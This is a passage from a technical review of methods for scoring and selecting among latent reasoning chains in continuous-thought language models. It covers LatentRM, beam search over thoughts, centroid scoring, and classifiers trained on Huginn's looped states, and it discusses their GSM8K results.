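You et al. designed their scorer, LatentRM, to compare attempts at the same question. It is a copy of Coconut with an added output that gives each thought $h_t$ a score $r_t$, based on the question and all the thoughts so far. For training, they sampled eight chains per problem and estimated the quality $y_t^{(n)}$ of each thought from 128 random completions. The standard error of each estimate is at most 4.4 percentage points, whereas with ten completions it could be as high as 15.8. They left out problems where the chains were all right or all wrong.

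At each step, a softmax turns the scores of the eight candidates into shares, and the loss rewards giving larger shares to better thoughts:

$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{m} \exp(r_t^{(m)})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_n y_t^{(n)} \log p_t^{(n)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same shares. A reward model therefore does no better by detecting an easy question and raising all its scores, a shortcut that was available to the earlier reward models.

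To choose an answer, the system adds up the scores along each chain and takes the chain with the highest total. You and colleagues tested what each part of the training contributed:

| Selection method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | 35.4% | 7.8% |
| Each thought judged separately, without comparison | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Labels taken only from the chain's own final answer | 30.7% | 6.0% |
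| Untrained scorer | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% | 6.1% |

(The paper gives the number of samples for these results as 8 in one place and 32 in another.)

The untrained scorer should do about as well as picking at random. If so, LatentRM added 6.5 points on GSM8K, but most of that gain recovered accuracy lost to the dropout. Coconut scores 34.0% in a single run without noise, so sampling and selection together added 1.4 points.

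The scorer also worked when the number of thoughts varied between four and six. You et al. divided each chain's total score by its length so that longer chains had no advantage, and accuracy rose from 32.4% without selection to 34.0% with 16 samples. Scoring 32 chains took 0.39 seconds per question, less than a third of the time needed to generate them.

### Beam search over thoughts

A scorer that rates unfinished chains can also guide the search during reasoning. You et al. set the beam size to the square root of the sample budget, so with a budget of 16 the system keeps four partial chains. At each step, it generates four random versions of the next thought for each chain, scores all 16, and keeps the four with the highest running totals. Over six steps this produces 96 thoughts, the same number as in 16 complete chains.

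Beam search did about as well as best-of-N on GSM8K and MultiArith but worse on GSM8K-Hard. You et al. attribute this to errors in the early scores. Suppose the thoughts in a correct chain score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and those in an incorrect chain score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Best-of-N compares the totals, 1.9 and 1.3, and picks the correct chain. A beam that can keep only one of them discards the correct chain after the first thought and cannot recover it. On GSM8K-Hard, where Coconut solves only about 7% of the problems, promising chains are rarer, so discarding one early is more likely to lose the answer.

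### Closeness to the centre

Agreement among attempts can also provide a score without a trained scorer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, take the hidden state at the last token of each attempt and rescale it to length 1, giving $\tilde{h}_i$. They start from the average $\mu$ of these vectors and repeatedly move it towards the places where they are densest:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|\tilde{h}_i - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i \tilde{h}_i}{\left\|\sum_i w_i \tilde{h}_i\right\|}$$

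Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances to the centre, so outliers have little influence. After about five rounds, the attempts closest to $\mu$ get the highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 attempts on GSM8K, 913 correct ones averaged 0.249 from the centre, while 34 incorrect ones averaged 1.029.

Because more than 90% of the attempts were correct, the centre was bound to lie among the correct ones. The method is in effect a majority vote that measures similarity between vectors instead of counting identical answers. When most attempts contain the same mistake, the centre should move towards that mistake, and Coconut's voting results suggest this would happen often.

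*Silence the Judge* also studies Qwen3 models that reason in text, so the last hidden state follows a complete written solution. It uses the scores as rewards in training, not to choose an answer for a user. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 82.3% with these rewards and 79.9% with rewards from an answer key. The answer-key baseline may have trained poorly, though, because on MATH the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 42.1% with answer-key rewards, compared with 65.8% when GPT-4o judged the answers.

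### Scoring a chain by the answers it leads to

*Latent Thought Credit* scores a chain of random soft tokens by the average reward of the answers it leads to, without examining the tokens themselves. The method needs an answer key, so it can train a model but cannot choose an answer to a new question. Its measurements do show how much sampled chains differ in average reward.

The paper's experiment used four sampled chains for each of 256 GSM8K questions, with 40 answers per chain. The success rates of chains for the same question had a typical standard deviation of about 16 percentage points before reinforcement learning and about 7 after. The variance among answers from a single chain was 1.5 times the variance between chains before training and 13 times afterwards.

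A single answer is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its chain. Before training, ranking two chains by one answer each had an error rate of 38%, counting a tie as half an error. Using eight answers each reduced this to 26%. After training, the error rate was 47% with one answer and still 44% with eight, compared with 50% for guessing. The chains had become so similar in quality that choosing the worse one lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

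### A looped model whose states predict correctness

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) obtained better results with Huginn, Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model, which repeats its layers. They started the loop from different random vectors to get different attempts, and trained a classifier on the states from all 32 repetitions to predict whether the answer was correct. The classifier scored a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one almost always on SVAMP and about 80% of the time on the MBPP programming problems.

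The selection rule accepts an attempt with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r$ is its score and $r_{\max}$ the best score in the sample. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attempt that scores 0.2 below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the rule becomes best-of-N. A larger $\beta$ guards against cases where the classifier gives a bad attempt the top score.

On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while majority voting reached 33.3%. On SVAMP, where the classifier was almost perfect, accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. The gain was small either because attempts at the same question rarely differed in correctness or because the classifier was again partly recognising easy questions.

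Huginn's states are also easier to score than Coconut's thoughts. Huginn has one vector for every token of its written output and produces the text directly from the last of these states, so the classifier's input is close to the written solution. The same method worked even better on ordinary text models, raising Llama 2 13B's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.6% to 53.4%, compared with 41.7% for voting.

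### Whether the scorer or the thoughts are the obstacle

The scorer causes at least part of the problem. In LatentRM's tests, better training labels alone raised accuracy from 30.7% to 35.4%, so the thoughts must contain information about correctness that a poorly trained scorer misses.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found more such information by decoding the arithmetic in each thought. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected, three times for each step. When they required only one successful check per step, they could verify a full line of reasoning for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2. Requiring all three lowered this to 67%. The rate for incorrect answers was up to 62 points lower. These checks could become a way to select among trajectories, but the correct and incorrect answers were to different questions, and easy questions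 may be easier to decode. The checks also need extra runs of the model, and they worked much worse for Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B.

The latent thoughts probably limit selection too, since LatentRM recovered little of the extra coverage despite its careful labels. But its scorer has only 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 solves just 16.5% of these problems when it answers directly, so a scorer this weak might also do badly on written solutions. Wang and colleagues compare their small gains with larger ones published for text, but they did not train a verifier of the same size on GPT-2's own written solutions. That experiment would show how much of the difficulty comes from reasoning in vectors and how much from using a very small scorer.
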